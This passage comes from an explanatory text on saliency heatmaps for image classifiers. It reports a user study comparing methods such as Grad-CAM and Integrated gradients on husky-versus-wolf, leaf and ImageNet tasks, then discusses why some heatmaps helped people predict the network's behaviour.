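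In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second involved leaves that only specialists can easily tell apart, and the third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. The table gives the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who saw no maps, so 1 means no benefit.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
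|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy in the last session from 62.9% to 84.1% for huskies and wolves, but no heatmap helped on ImageNet. Each group had about 30 people per task, so small differences between methods may be due to chance, and the table gives no clear reason to prefer either shares or sensitivities.

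This experiment is closer to the contrastive question than to the decompositional one, because the participants had to work out how the network would respond to a different image. But they needed a general rule, whereas both questions concern a single photograph. Deletion tests and similar measures did not predict which heatmaps would help. A better predictor was how hard it was to tell from the heatmap what the network had responded to. Someone who sees snow highlighted behind several wolves can guess the rule, but if a dog's face is highlighted, the network could have responded to the shape of the snout, the colour of the fur or the distance between the eyes.
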